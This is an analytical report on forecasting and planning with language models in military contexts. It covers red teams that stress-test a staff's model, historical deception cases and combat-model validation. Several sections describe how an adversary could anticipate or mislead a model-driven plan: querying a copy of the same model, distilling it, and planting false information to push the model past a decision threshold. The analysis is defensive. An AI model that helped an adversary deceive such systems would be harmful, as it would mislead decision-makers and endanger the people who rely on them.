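With nine combinations, the staff could have solved the whole game directly. The procedure is useful when each side has millions of possible plans, because it may need to examine only a small fraction of them. In games that large, nobody can compute an exact best response, so researchers train an approximate one instead. This extension is called policy-space response oracles, and Tseng and colleagues suggest it as a possible remedy for Go programs, though they did not test it. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through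 Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) uses a related method, in which a language model repeatedly writes a new policy to beat a summary of the opponent's past policies. When the responses are approximate, "neither side can improve" means only that the search found no improvement.

The result also depends on the simulator. If its map omitted the ford, the procedure would stop at step 4 and report an exploitability of zero, but a real enemy would cross at the ford. Wrong success rates would also make the result misleading. If the river is low and the true rates at the ford are 0.80 undefended and 0.20 defended, an attacker there has a 0.75 chance of success under the twelve lots, while the staff expects 0.50.

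Such errors are especially dangerous here because each oracle searches for whatever wins in the simulator, including its mistakes. KataGo's passing problem is a mild example, since the attacker won through a scoring convention that human players would not have applied. In a combat simulation, the defenders' oracle might choose a plan that works only because the program lets tanks cross a marsh. More rounds of the procedure would then fit the plan more closely to the simulator without making it any safer.

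### Robust decision making

Robust decision making assumes that the simulator and the picture of the enemy may both be wrong. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at RAND, building on Bankes's work on exploratory models. The analyst runs each candidate plan against many combinations of enemy behaviour and uncertain facts, and looks for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them. The analyst then finds out what the failures have in common and changes the plan accordingly.

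Suppose the staff can tolerate a successful attack with probability up to 0.55. The table gives the attacker's chance of success against two plans.

| Attacker's behaviour | Always defend north | Draw from twelve lots |
|---|---|---|
| As in the historical record | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Always south | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Always the ford | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Always the ford, river low | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Defending the north fails in two rows, and drawing lots fails in one. Both fail when the river is low, so the staff should measure the river or mine the ford. The main attraction of the method is that it replaces a question the staff can't settle, what the enemy is thinking, with a measurement of the river's depth.

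The approach needs no forecast, but it doesn't produce a probability. Passing three rows out of four does not mean a plan has a 75 per cent chance of holding, because somebody chose which behaviours to list as rows. A list of behaviours that officers find natural will leave out the surprising ones, and language models may not write a better one, because their simulated commanders vary too little. Adding the opponent's best response to each plan as a further row would improve the list with little extra work.

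Robustness also has a drawback, as the first row of the table shows, but trying to exploit an opponent's habits is risky too. *StratFormer* (2026), on poker-like games, notes that a best response to a wrong model of the opponent can be highly exploitable. *SAGE* (2026) describes a compromise in which an agent exploits an opponent's regular habits when it finds them and keeps an equilibrium strategy as a reference when it doesn't.

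### Red teams with access to the model

A red team is a group that plays the enemy and tries to defeat a plan. Most red teams see the plan or the scenario. To test a forecasting model, they also need access to the version of the model that the staff uses, the staff's prompts, some of the model's past forecasts and enough time to experiment. Their task is to find a course of action that the enemy could carry out, that would achieve the enemy's aims, and to which the model assigns a low probability.

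The staff can vary the teams' access to learn which secrets matter. One team might know only which company made the model, a second might have a copy to query, and a third might also have the prompts. If the first team does as well as the third, keeping the prompts secret gives little protection. Some teams should work without any access, so that the staff can isolate its effect. By the usual sample-size calculation, detecting a rise in the attacker's success from 36 to 60 per cent takes about 64 games with access and 64 without. The largest Pentagon studies that Compton described had only 20 to 30 games, and an exercise of that size could reliably detect only larger effects.

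Unlike a trained attacker, people can think of a ford that is missing from the simulator and reject a trick that works only because of a programming error. But a trained attacker can search for longer, and in Go it found a weakness that years of human play had missed. A Go expert then learned to exploit it with the ring attack by studying the program's games, which shows that the two combine well. It would be sensible to let a program search for weaknesses and have the red team judge which of them a real enemy could use.

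The red team still consists of the staff's own colleagues. They may exploit habits an enemy has had no chance to observe, or miss a move that would be obvious to an officer trained in another army.

### Cost, access and what a pass would prove

| Procedure | Main cost | Access required | What passing would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker | Computing, often for very many games | A frozen copy to query and a simulator that scores results | This attacker found no large weakness within its budget |
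| Repeated-game tournament | Model queries | Ability to play the model | The model copes with the strategies entered |
| Human tournament | Months of players' time | Ability to play the AI, preferably frozen | Players found no repeatable trick in the time allowed |
| Double oracle | Many rounds of searching and solving | A simulator that can run both sides' plans | Within the simulator, the search found no better response |
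| Robust decision making | Many simulation runs | A simulator, but not the forecaster | The plan is tolerable under the listed conditions |
| Red team with access | Skilled people's time | The model, prompts and past forecasts | Capable people with that access could not defeat it |

A staff with a few weeks would probably gain most from giving a small red team a copy of the model, then building a robust-decision table that includes whatever the team finds. Neither step needs a trained attacker, and one realistic plan that the model rates as very unlikely is enough to change where the brigade goes. The double oracle makes sense where the physics is well understood and both sides' options are easy to list, as in placing air defences against missiles of known range.

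A pass applies only to the version tested, so a new model or a rewritten prompt calls for a new attack.

All six procedures estimate what an enemy could gain by adapting, but not how likely the enemy is to adapt. The staff at the two bridges needed to know that likelihood before deciding whether to draw lots. Evidence about it has to come from what real opponents have done when they could guess what the other side expected.

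## Case histories: how opponents anticipate or shape a forecast

### Operation Fortitude, 1944

In the spring of 1944 the German high command had to forecast where the Allies would land in France. The obvious answer was the Pas de Calais, the stretch of coast closest to England. The Allies had chosen Normandy, further west, and ran a deception plan called Operation Fortitude to keep German forces elsewhere. One part of the plan threatened Norway, and the other threatened Calais with a fictitious army group in south-east England under General George Patton, who toured the area as if inspecting troops. The University of Sydney's *Double Cross 1944* (2024) describes the tents, tanks and aircraft, many of them props from London stage magicians, that the Allies moved around for German reconnaissance planes to photograph. A double agent code-named Garbo sent the Germans reports from 27 invented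 agents.

Deceivers usually have to guess what their target believes, but the Allies could check by decrypting German radio messages. They could see which false stories were working and reinforce them, as *A Bodyguard of Lies* (2019) explains.

After the landings on 6 June, the German 15th Army stayed at Calais. The usual explanation is that Garbo's reports persuaded Hitler that Normandy was a diversion. HistoryNet repeats this explanation but then doubts it because of Mary Kathryn Barbier's book *D-Day Deception*. According to the bookseller DiscountMags' description of the book, Barbier argues that the Allies carried out the deception well but that it made very little difference to the invasion's outcome.

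The disagreement is hard to settle because Calais was the natural place to expect a landing, even without deception. Suppose, for illustration, that there was an 80 per cent chance that the Germans would keep the 15th Army there without Fortitude, and a 95 per cent chance with it. Fortitude would then have added only 15 percentage points. The decrypted messages show what the Germans believed, which is much better evidence than historians usually have, but they can't show what the Germans would have believed without the deception.

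The German forecast of a landing at Calais was self-negating if the Allies avoided Calais because the Germans expected them there and had prepared for it. Operation Fortitude, by contrast, stopped the Germans from correcting a forecast that was already wrong. Such deception is worse for a forecaster than an opponent's change of plans. The Germans could not have fixed their forecast by giving more weight to the latest intelligence, because the Allies were fabricating some of it.

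### Israel's alert in spring 1973

In April and May 1973 Israel had reason to think that Egypt and Syria might attack, but they did not do so until October. The accepted version in Israel and the West is that they were about to attack in the spring and that Israel deterred them, partly by calling up some of its reserves. If so, the warning was self-negating and very valuable.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes most of this, using records of Israeli government and general staff meetings and Egyptian memoirs. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent, that the measures they took were meant for the medium and long term, and that the army called up the reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

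On this account, the failure of a forecasting rule alarmed the Israelis. Their intelligence service had assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike Israel's interior, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. In April, Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt, so the rule no longer excluded war. The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. This was a good forecast, but the army did not follow the directive when the time came.

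The dispute matters for anyone who backtests a language model on this case. Suppose the model gives a 70 per cent chance of war in May 1973. No war came that month, so the forecast has a squared error of 0.49, worse than the 0.25 for answering "50 per cent". If the alert deterred a real attack, 70 per cent may have been a good estimate of the risk without the alert, but if the reserves were there for a parade, the forecast was probably just too high. The tester has to decide between these accounts before scoring the answer. A model that learned the accepted version from its training text may also have learned that partial mobilisation deters attacks, even though this mobilisation may not have been meant to deter anyone.

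Archives can show whether Israel meant the call-up as a deterrent and whether Egypt had set a date, but not what Egypt would have done if Israel had held no parade.

According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), an Israeli army inquiry found that before the October 1973 war, Egypt and Syria knew how much weight Israel gave to its assessment of Arab fear, so they supplied plenty of false information about how frightened they were. They only needed to know which input mattered most to Israel's forecast, not the forecast in detail.

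### The published forecast of 2022

The United States began by warning Russia privately. In spring 2021, Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, and American intelligence indicated that Vladimir Putin might use a speech on 21 April to justify military action. President Biden phoned him a week before the speech and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and a day later the Russian army declared its exercises over. According to Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), based on interviews with more than 100 insiders, the offer seemed to have defused the threat. Some CIA analysts later concluded that Putin had probably decided on war in the first half of 2020. If he had died in autumn 2021, before the invasion, historians might now cite the call as successful deterrence.

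The troops returned that autumn, and this time the United States made its forecast public. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes what followed. On 3 December 2021 the White House deliberately leaked an assessment to the *Washington Post* that Russia was planning an offensive on several fronts in early 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. In January officials said that Russia had placed operatives in eastern Ukraine to stage a fake attack on its own side, and was recruiting Ukrainian politicians for a new government. On 3 February they described a Russian plan for a propaganda video with actors playing mourners. Russia invaded on 24 February.

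These officials hoped their forecast would be wrong. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council on 17 February that he had come to prevent a war, and he believed that publicity had held it off so far.

The forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine came true even though it was published. The smaller forecasts, that Russia would stage pretexts for the invasion, are more likely to have prevented what they predicted. According to *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (Riemer, 2022), exposing the secret operations apparently made Russia cancel or at least change them. This is plausible, since a fake video is not much use once everyone expects it. But the public record can't easily confirm it, because it would look much the same if the plots had never existed.

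The timing is even harder to interpret. On 13 February an American official named 16 February as the likely date, but Russia did not invade that day. Jones judges that disclosure probably disrupted and delayed the Russian plans. Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, report that Western officials expected Putin to avoid attacking during the Beijing Winter Olympics, which ended on 20 February, so the Games could also explain a delay. Riemer thinks disclosure bought Ukraine time but allows that it may have hastened the attack. The public evidence is compatible with a delay, an acceleration or no effect, and Riemer concedes that the contribution of disclosure may never be known.

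The main forecast, that Russia would invade, survived publication because invading still looked like Putin's best move. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, and Putin expected to withstand sanctions and win quickly. (American and British intelligence also wrongly expected a quick Russian victory.) Riemer and Sobelman (2023) make the general point in *Coercive Disclosure* that this kind of publicity can fail against a determined opponent.

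Ukraine also did little to make Putin reconsider. President Zelensky feared that a war scare would wreck the economy, and his security council rejected martial law as late as 22 February, so the army could not openly move into better positions. The episode therefore shows that a public forecast can be right when the opponent loses little if others expect its move. It is poor evidence about an opponent like the attacker at the two bridges, whose success depends on where the defenders go.

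### Reflexive control

Soviet theorists tried to develop a method for shaping an enemy's decisions, which they called reflexive control. Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, traces the idea to the mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre in 1965. Thomas (2004), in *Russia’s Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, defines it as giving an opponent specially prepared information so that the opponent voluntarily makes the decision one wants.

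The method starts with what Russian writers call the enemy's "filter", the concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to separate true information from false and useful from useless. The controlling side studies the filter, finds its weak link and sends information that will get through. In 1973 the weak link was Israel's reliance on signs of Arab fear.

Colonel S. Leonenko, writing in 1995, described degrees of reflex. If defenders keep their brigade at the southern bridge only because its barracks are there, they are ignoring the attacker, and their degree is zero. An attacker who knows this and goes north has a degree of one. Defenders who foresee that and move north have a degree of two, and an attacker who foresees the move and goes south has a degree of three.

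According to the theory, the side with the highest degree has the best chance of winning. This seems wrong as a general rule. If the defenders never left their barracks, the attacker with a degree of three will run straight into them. It pays to be one step ahead of the opponent, but being three steps ahead can be as bad as being behind. (A mixed strategy avoids having to guess the opponent's degree.)

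In 1999 a naval officer, Captain F. Chausov, proposed measuring a plan's risk as the difference between how well it works if the enemy reacts as intended and how well it is sure to work whatever the enemy does. Suppose the defenders put their brigade in the north and try to convince the attacker that it is in the south. With the success rates used earlier for the two bridges, they hold with probability 0.70 if the attacker believes them and 0.40 if not, so the risk is 0.30. If they instead draw lots, with the best odds, to decide where the brigade goes, they hold with probability 0.52 either way, so the risk is zero. The deception is the better choice only if the attacker is more than 40 per cent likely to believe it (0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.52).

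Major General M. D. Ionov listed practical techniques, including threats, mock installations, deliberately losing documents and shortening the time the enemy has to decide. The most relevant to language models is influencing the enemy's "decision-making algorithm", for example by publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine. A model that learned about Russian commanders from Russian manuals could have learned from doctrine written to mislead.

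The writings on reflexive control are good evidence of what Russian officers have thought worth trying, but weaker evidence that it succeeds. One of Thomas's main examples is from October 1993, when members of the Russian parliament were occupying their building in Moscow. The security services reputedly let protesters overrun a police communications post and then broadcast a fake conversation about storming the building and killing the speaker. Within minutes the speaker and his main ally told the crowd to seize the television station instead, which gave President Yeltsin a reason to act against them. The two men might have done so anyway. Some Russians also count the American Strategic Defense Initiative as reflexive control, because it led the Soviet Union to overspend. If any damaging mistake by an opponent can count, the theory is almost impossible to refute.

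The ambition to shape an opponent's behaviour appears in American as well as Russian work. Annett (2026), writing at the US National Defense University, says in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that advantage comes from decisions that steer an opponent towards predictable behaviour, but offers no evidence that AI can do this.

### Five ways to get at a model-driven plan

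An opponent facing a staff that relies on a language model has at least five options. Planting information lets the opponent shape the staff's plan, and the others let the opponent anticipate it.

| What the opponent does | Evidence that it can be done | Evidence that it would work against a model-driven war plan |
|---|---|---|
| Queries the same public model | Good, from experiments in games | Indirect |
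| Copies the model by distillation | Strong | Argument only |
| Reads the doctrine the model relies on | Good for human staffs, from 1973 | Indirect |
| Watches past decisions | Good, from games | Indirect, and better for repeated decisions |
| Plants misleading information | Strong for human staffs and sensors | Argument, with strong historical parallels |

Central Command used Claude, a commercial model, in the Iran campaign. An opponent who knows which model a staff uses could describe the situation to a copy and see what it recommends. Repeated runs would show the odds of each answer, though not necessarily the answer the staff received. If the model recommends the northern bridge in 70 per cent of runs and the staff asks only once, an opponent who guesses "north" will be right 70 per cent of the time. If the staff instead asks fifty times and takes the most common answer, an opponent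 who does the same with an identical model and prompt will get the same result more than 99 per cent of the time. Repeating the question is a sensible way to deal with an inconsistent model, but it also makes the staff easier to predict.

The opponent is unlikely to have the same prompt, though, and even the order of the options can change a model's advice. The Go experiments therefore remain the best evidence for this route, but the attackers in them knew exactly what position the program was facing, and an opponent in a crisis would not have that certainty.

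The US Army's COA-GPT experiment put military doctrine into the model's prompt, and an enemy can read most American doctrine. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war showed that knowing an opponent's rules of assessment can be enough to mislead it. It is unclear whether a language model follows doctrine more closely than officers do. If it does, an enemy would learn more about likely American plans from reading doctrine than it used to.

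**Past decisions.** Observers of the Iran campaign could look for patterns in thousands of strikes, but a staff may choose where to defend a river only once. An enemy should therefore learn more about targeting habits than about strategy from past decisions. The record will mix the model's suggestions with the officers' changes to them, but this hardly matters to an enemy who wants to predict what the staff as a whole will do.

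**Planted information** has the longest record of use against people. Thomas notes that Yugoslav forces also fooled NATO's sensors over Kosovo, which led NATO to fire at fake targets. White (2026), of the US Army War College, warns that an enemy could feed false signals to predictive systems to trigger the responses it wants. White is most concerned about systems that act automatically once their confidence passes a set threshold. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, lists spoofing and corrupted data among the reasons AI will not eliminate strategic surprise. White and Brenner both offer arguments, and neither reports a successful attack on a language model.

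An enemy that knows the threshold has a much easier task. The staff that could also keep its brigade midway between the bridges should move it north only if the probability of a northern attack is above about 64 per cent. If its forecast is 60 per cent, one planted report can change the decision by looking slightly more than 1.2 times as likely under a northern attack as under a southern one, which is very weak evidence. A model that weighs each new report perfectly would still lead the staff to move the brigade, because the error would be in treating the source as reliable.

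An adversary may be able to mislead a forecaster without lying. In early 2022 Dmitry Kozak, Putin's negotiator on Ukraine, spoke often to Zelensky's chief of staff. Neither Kozak nor Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, knew about the invasion plan. If Kozak reassured the Ukrainians, he was probably sincere. A language model given Russian diplomatic statements from that winter would have received many denials from people who believed them.

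### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer can do this by querying the teacher, without access to its internals. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation is now commonly used to create synthetic training data, unlike the original method, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says it can help at both main stages of training, when a model first learns from huge amounts of text and when its developer later refines it.

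There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American AI models on a large scale. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, attributes more than 13 million exchanges to one developer, MiniMax. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military and defence industry have worked on distilling models without detection, and that Chinese institutions use or propose to use distilled models in fields including military operations.

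Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems because they can harvest the logic of the public models underneath. Through distillation, a student model inherits its teacher's logic and comes close to its performance at a fraction of the cost. Elbaum cites the gap between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard, which narrowed from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent, but accepts that distillation's exact share of the catch-up is hard to measure.

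This is an argument about losing a lead in capability. The evidence doesn't imply that China could "harvest the logic" and so work out what an American staff will do, and Elbaum cites no case of an opponent predicting a plan this way. A student model that learned to write code or solve problems from Claude's answers has acquired some of Claude's skills, but it may still choose differently in a crisis. The escalation experiments showed that even one model's choices vary greatly with the prompt.

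A researcher could test whether distillation helps an opponent anticipate a model's choices. The researcher would give the same few hundred military scenarios to the original model, a student distilled from it, and an unrelated model of similar ability, then count how often each of the other two chose the same course of action as the original. If the student agreed with the original much more often than the unrelated model did, an opponent could use the student to anticipate the original's choices. If not, the opponent would do better to query the original while it is still on sale.

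### Are plans made with a model easier to predict?

The main counterargument is that a staff adds private data, words its own prompts and lets officers choose, so its decisions may differ from what a public model recommends. Elbaum's article supports part of this. The Pentagon has agreements to run leading models on classified networks with no outside connection, and Elbaum wants it to refine them with fresh data from each theatre of operations. An opponent's copy of the public version would lack that data. The Pentagon also uses several AI vendors, so an opponent may not know which model to copy.

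Private data is probably the best of these protections against an opponent who wants to anticipate the plan. It helps less against one who wants to shape it, because much of the data from a theatre of operations is about the enemy, who can influence what sensors and agents see. For example, the German photographs of Patton's army were private data, but the Allies had influenced what they showed.

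Varied prompts make the model's answer harder to guess, but accidental variation is a poor substitute for a mixed strategy. If rewording a question moves the brigade from one bridge to the other, the enemy can't easily predict its position, but the staff has chosen that position for no good reason and with the wrong odds for each bridge.

People can change the result completely, as planners at US Forces Japan did when they rejected all the models' descriptions of their headquarters. But officers can anchor on a model's first suggestion, as an Army War College team did when it relied on the AI tool Donovan. An enemy who could guess that suggestion would have known a lot about the team's plan.

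Opponents could predict human staffs long before those staffs used models. Thomas describes reflexive control as exploiting commanders' habits, biographies and psychological weaknesses, and both the Germans in 1944 and the Israelis in 1973 had expectations that their enemies understood well. An opponent's ability to predict a model-driven plan therefore counts against the model only if the plan is easier to predict than the one the same officers would have made on their own. A model that suggested options they would never have considered might make them harder to predict.

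A model does seem easier to deceive than a human staff in one respect, because an opponent who has the same model can secretly test many deceptions on it, with little effort, before choosing one. The Allies had to try theirs on the German high command itself and wait for decrypted messages to show whether they had worked. If several headquarters use the same model, a deception that works on one may also work on the others.

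An experiment could test whether this outweighs the protections. Staffs could plan the same scenarios with and without a model, while a red team with a copy of the model tried to predict the course of action they chose. If the red team correctly predicted 40 per cent of the unaided plans and 60 per cent of the aided ones, detecting the difference reliably would take about 97 plans of each kind.

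## Combat models and wargames tested against past wars

The staff at the two bridges could calculate its mixed strategy only because it knew how often an attack on each would succeed. In practice, such numbers come from combat models, which calculate who wins a battle, the losses, and how fast the winner advances. A combat model doesn't have to predict which bridge the enemy will choose, so it should be easier to check against history than a simulated commander.

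*Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) describes how Major W. R. Livermore adapted the German wargame rules for the US Army in the 1880s. Livermore compared their casualty tables with records from the American Civil War and two Prussian wars, found that the tables usually predicted too few casualties, and adjusted them. He did not run the stricter test of trying the adjusted tables on a war he had not used to adjust them, and most later attempts to test wargames against past wars also omit it.

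### Dupuy's criterion

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who became a military historian, proposed an unusually explicit standard. Dupuy (1990), in *Military History and Validation of Combat Models*, argued that a model is validated only when it consistently reproduces the results of a number of modern battles, and gave three rules of thumb:

- The model should pick the winner about four times out of five.
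- Its average casualty rate over five battles should be within a factor of about 1.5 of the historical average.
- Its average rate of advance over five battles should be within the same factor.

A poor model can satisfy these rules. Suppose each side lost 10 per cent of its troops in each of five battles, and a model predicts 2 per cent for three of them and 22 per cent for the other two. The model's average is exactly right, but each forecast is badly wrong. Five battles are also too few to test the first rule, because someone tossing a coin would pick at least four of the five winners 19 per cent of the time.

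Many analysts preferred data from weapons tests and field exercises to war diaries because it was more precise. Dupuy replied that soldiers in an exercise are not afraid of being killed. His best evidence was a study by David Rowland, a British analyst. In British exercises with simulated weapons, defensive rifle fire almost always stopped an attack, whereas in real wars attacks often succeeded. Rowland examined more than 100 small battles and found that troops performed worse under real fire than in exercises by a factor of 7 to 10. Dupuy thought that errors in historical records were generally smaller than a factor of two, so he considered even poor records a better guide than exercor test data.

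Dupuy also described a case in which analysts dismissed a failed test. In the early 1960s, analysts at NATO's military headquarters in Europe ran a model called ATLAS on the German invasion of 1940. In the simulation, the Allies, who had more and better tanks, ended up on the Rhine. After the analysts adjusted the model, the Allies reached Berlin. The analysts concluded that the example was worthless because weapons had changed so much in 20 years. Dupuy, who had a rival model, thought ATLAS had failed because it could not represent German strategy or the difference in fighting quality between the two armies.

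### Tests of Dupuy's own model

Dupuy's later model, the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model (TNDM), compares the two sides' strength after adjusting for factors such as terrain and fighting quality. Its parameters are based on 149 historical engagements, most of them above battalion level. In 1996 and 1997 The Dupuy Institute, the research group that continues his work, tested the model on 76 battalion-level battles from the First World War onwards.

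Christopher Lawrence, who ran the test, measured casualty errors in percentage points. In a battle called North Wood I, for example, the attackers lost 9.6 per cent of their troops and the model predicted 20.6 per cent, an error of 11 points. The final results were:

| Period | Attacker's losses within 5 points | Defender's losses within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | 70% of battles | 70% of battles |
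| Second World War | Almost 75% | Almost 75% |
| After 1945 | 60% | About 55% |

This is a respectable record for something as chaotic as a battalion attack, but the scoring is lenient when losses are low. A forecast of 7 per cent losses counts as a success if the attackers lost 3 per cent.

The more serious problem is that the testers knew how each battle had ended. The Dupuy Institute first ran each battle with both sides equal in quality, used the result to estimate how much better one side must have fought, and put that value into a second run. A staff planning an attack cannot do this, because the battle hasn't happened yet. Even with this information, the model could be wrong. At Tu-Vu, where the Viet Minh overran a Moroccan garrison, it still predicted that the defenders would win. It predicted 208 casualties for the attackers and 140 for the defenders, while The Dupuy Institute gives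 the real figures as 1,200 and 250.

Lawrence also added corrections after seeing where the model's predictions were wrong. The model predicted too few casualties in battles shorter than four hours, so he scaled up its predictions for them. It also predicted too few in seven battles against the Japanese, so he multiplied the predicted casualties on both sides by 2.5 to allow for armies that put the objective far ahead of their own losses. He expected critics to call these corrections "fudges".

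Lawrence took the Japanese correction of 2.5 from the Second World War and applied it unchanged to 15 later battles, most of them involving Vietnamese communist forces. He expected it to be too high, but it fitted well. This is close to a genuine prediction, but he had already looked at the casualty data when he decided which armies belonged in the category, and he included Indonesia based on one battle. He suggested testing the idea on Soviet, North Korean and Chinese forces, which would have been much better evidence if someone had named the armies before looking up their losses.

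### Lanchester's equations

Many combat models calculate casualties with equations that the British engineer F. W. Lanchester published during the First World War. The equations have three basic versions. In each, x and y are the numbers of troops on the two sides, and a and b measure how quickly each side suffers losses.

| Law | Losses per day | What a side's losses depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Square | x loses ay, y loses bx | The number of enemies |
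| Linear | x loses axy, y loses bxy | The number of enemies times its own number |
| Logarithmic | x loses ax, y loses by | Its own number only |

Lanchester associated the square law with modern aimed fire, where many soldiers can shoot at the same target, and the linear law with duels or with fire spread over an area. The logarithmic law came later, from data, and oddly implies that the size of the enemy force makes no difference to a side's loss rate.

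Suppose 1,000 defenders face 500 attackers of equal quality, and each soldier puts 0.1 of an enemy out of action per day. Under the square law, the attackers lose 100 on the first day and the defenders lose 50. On the second day, 950 defenders face 400 attackers, so the attackers lose 95 and the defenders lose 40. The smaller side loses a growing share of its remaining troops each day, 20 per cent on the first and about 24 per cent on the second. If losses are continuous, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant, so when the last attacker falls the defenders have √(1,000² − 500²) = 866 left, having lost 134.

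Under the linear law with equal quality, the two sides always lose the same number, so the defenders lose 500 and finish with 500. Under the logarithmic law, both sides lose the same percentage every day, so the defenders keep their two-to-one advantage indefinitely. A staff that chose the wrong law could misjudge its own casualties by a factor of nearly four, even if it knew the size and quality of both forces exactly.

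To tell from historical records whether the square or the linear law is right, an analyst needs daily figures for both sides, which are very rare. If a record contains only the numbers at the start and end of one battle, the analyst can make either law fit by choosing suitable values of a and b.

### A good fit on Iwo Jima

In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the square law to the battle of Iwo Jima, and for decades analysts treated his result as a verification. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, repeated the work with modern computing. The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse. Engel's version had an R² of 0.994.

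Stymfal found that the logarithmic law scored 0.94 and the linear law 0.90, so a high score is not enough to tell which law is right. The record also has daily figures for the Americans only.

The scores are high partly because they measure how closely the equations match the number of American troops in action each day. Most of that curve follows from the landings alone, with 54,000 troops at first and then 6,000 and 13,000 more. Daily losses are much harder to match. When Stymfal calculated the American loss coefficient for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall, although it should be constant under the law.

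### The Ardennes and Kursk

Two large databases later provided better data. One covers the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, and the other covers 15 days of the battle of Kursk in July 1943. Each gives daily strengths and losses for both sides.

Bracken's *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995) found that the linear law fitted best. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the same battle. Dinges's *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (2001) favoured the linear law for Kursk, while Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce's *Putting the art before the force* (2010) found overwhelming support for the logarithmic law. Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) found that all three laws fitted both battles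 about equally badly.

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bracken | Ardennes, 10 of 33 days | Linear law best |
| Fricker | Ardennes, whole campaign, with air sorties | Logarithmic law best |
| Dinges | Kursk, only units fighting that day | R² of 0.62 linear, 0.54 logarithmic, 0.29 square |
| Lucas and Turkes | Both battles | R² of about 0.3 (Ardennes) and 0.1 (Kursk) for all three |
| Pincombe and colleagues | Kursk, ratio of Soviet to German losses | Logarithmic law only |

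Part of the disagreement comes from choices that look harmless. Bracken left out most of the campaign because the intensity of the fighting varied. Dinges counted only units that were actually fighting, which raised the scores considerably. Analysts also have to combine soldiers, tanks and guns into one number, and no agreed method exists for weighting them. (This mattered less than one might expect. When Dinges replaced his best weights with Bracken's, R² fell only from 0.62 to 0.55.)

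A deeper reason is that the laws fit the data almost equally well. Dinges reports that for Kursk the total error hardly changes over a wide range of equations, so a small change in how an analyst handles the data can greatly change which equation fits best. Lucas and Turkes conclude that it does not matter in practice which law one uses, because with the right coefficients they all give about the same result. That is true of a battle whose losses are already known, but the laws can give very different predictions for a future battle, as the example with 1,000 defenders shows.

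Commanders' expectations may also distort the data. A general who expects heavy losses in one sector sends more troops there. The record will then show large forces suffering large losses, even if their size did not cause the losses. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders do this but doubt that it explains why the data support the logarithmic law.

They found that the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet troops, correlated strongly (0.89) with Soviet losses. But from the fourth day onwards, German ammunition use had no relation to the number of German soldiers in the battle, so troop numbers couldn't predict it. The correlation with losses helps to explain Kursk, but is little use for forecasting, because nobody knows beforehand how much the troops will fire.

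The most damaging result comes from Lucas and Dinges's *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), which divided the Battle of Kursk into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal. According to Pincombe and colleagues, this raised R² to about 0.8 for all three Lanchester laws. But a model that simply used the average losses for each phase also scored 0.8. Once an analyst knew the kind of fighting, the sizes of the two forces added almost nothing to the fit. Any new forecasting method, including a language model, should have to beat a baseline this simple.

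Researchers are still looking for a better equation. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports an R² above 0.95 for German forces at Kursk, and finds that the standard square law often does worse than simply predicting the average. Some of the new model's score seems to come from fitting force strength, as was done for Iwo Jima, instead of daily losses. Because researchers have tried so many models on the same few battles, a better fit to Kursk is weaker evidence than a decent forecast of a battle that nobody had used before.

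### The base of sand

Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, argued that the Pentagon was becoming dependent on combat models without checking what they were based on. Both men built such models for a living. They made several specific complaints:

- The Pentagon spent little on collecting evidence about combat and made little systematic use of history.
- Organisations accepted a new model if it gave the same answers as the old one or agreed with the senior officer's impressions.
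- Models calculated casualties in great detail but reduced strategy, tactics and command to stereotypes buried in the data.
- Studies reached contradictory conclusions and nobody made them resolve the contradictions.

In 1989, NATO wanted to know the smallest force that could defend its front. Estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the analysts who presented them did not at first mention any uncertainty. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the models in use dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

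Davis and Blumenthal also observed that the raw ratio of forces had historically been unrelated to who won. The results made sense once the ratio was adjusted for terrain, preparation, training and organisation. But some of those values may not be known before a battle, so the models were sometimes better at describing a battle afterwards than at predicting it. Dupuy's model has the same problem, because its testers worked out each army's fighting quality from the battle itself.

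The complaint predates 1991. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes John Stockfish, a RAND author who in 1975 called for a major shift of talent from building models to gathering evidence.

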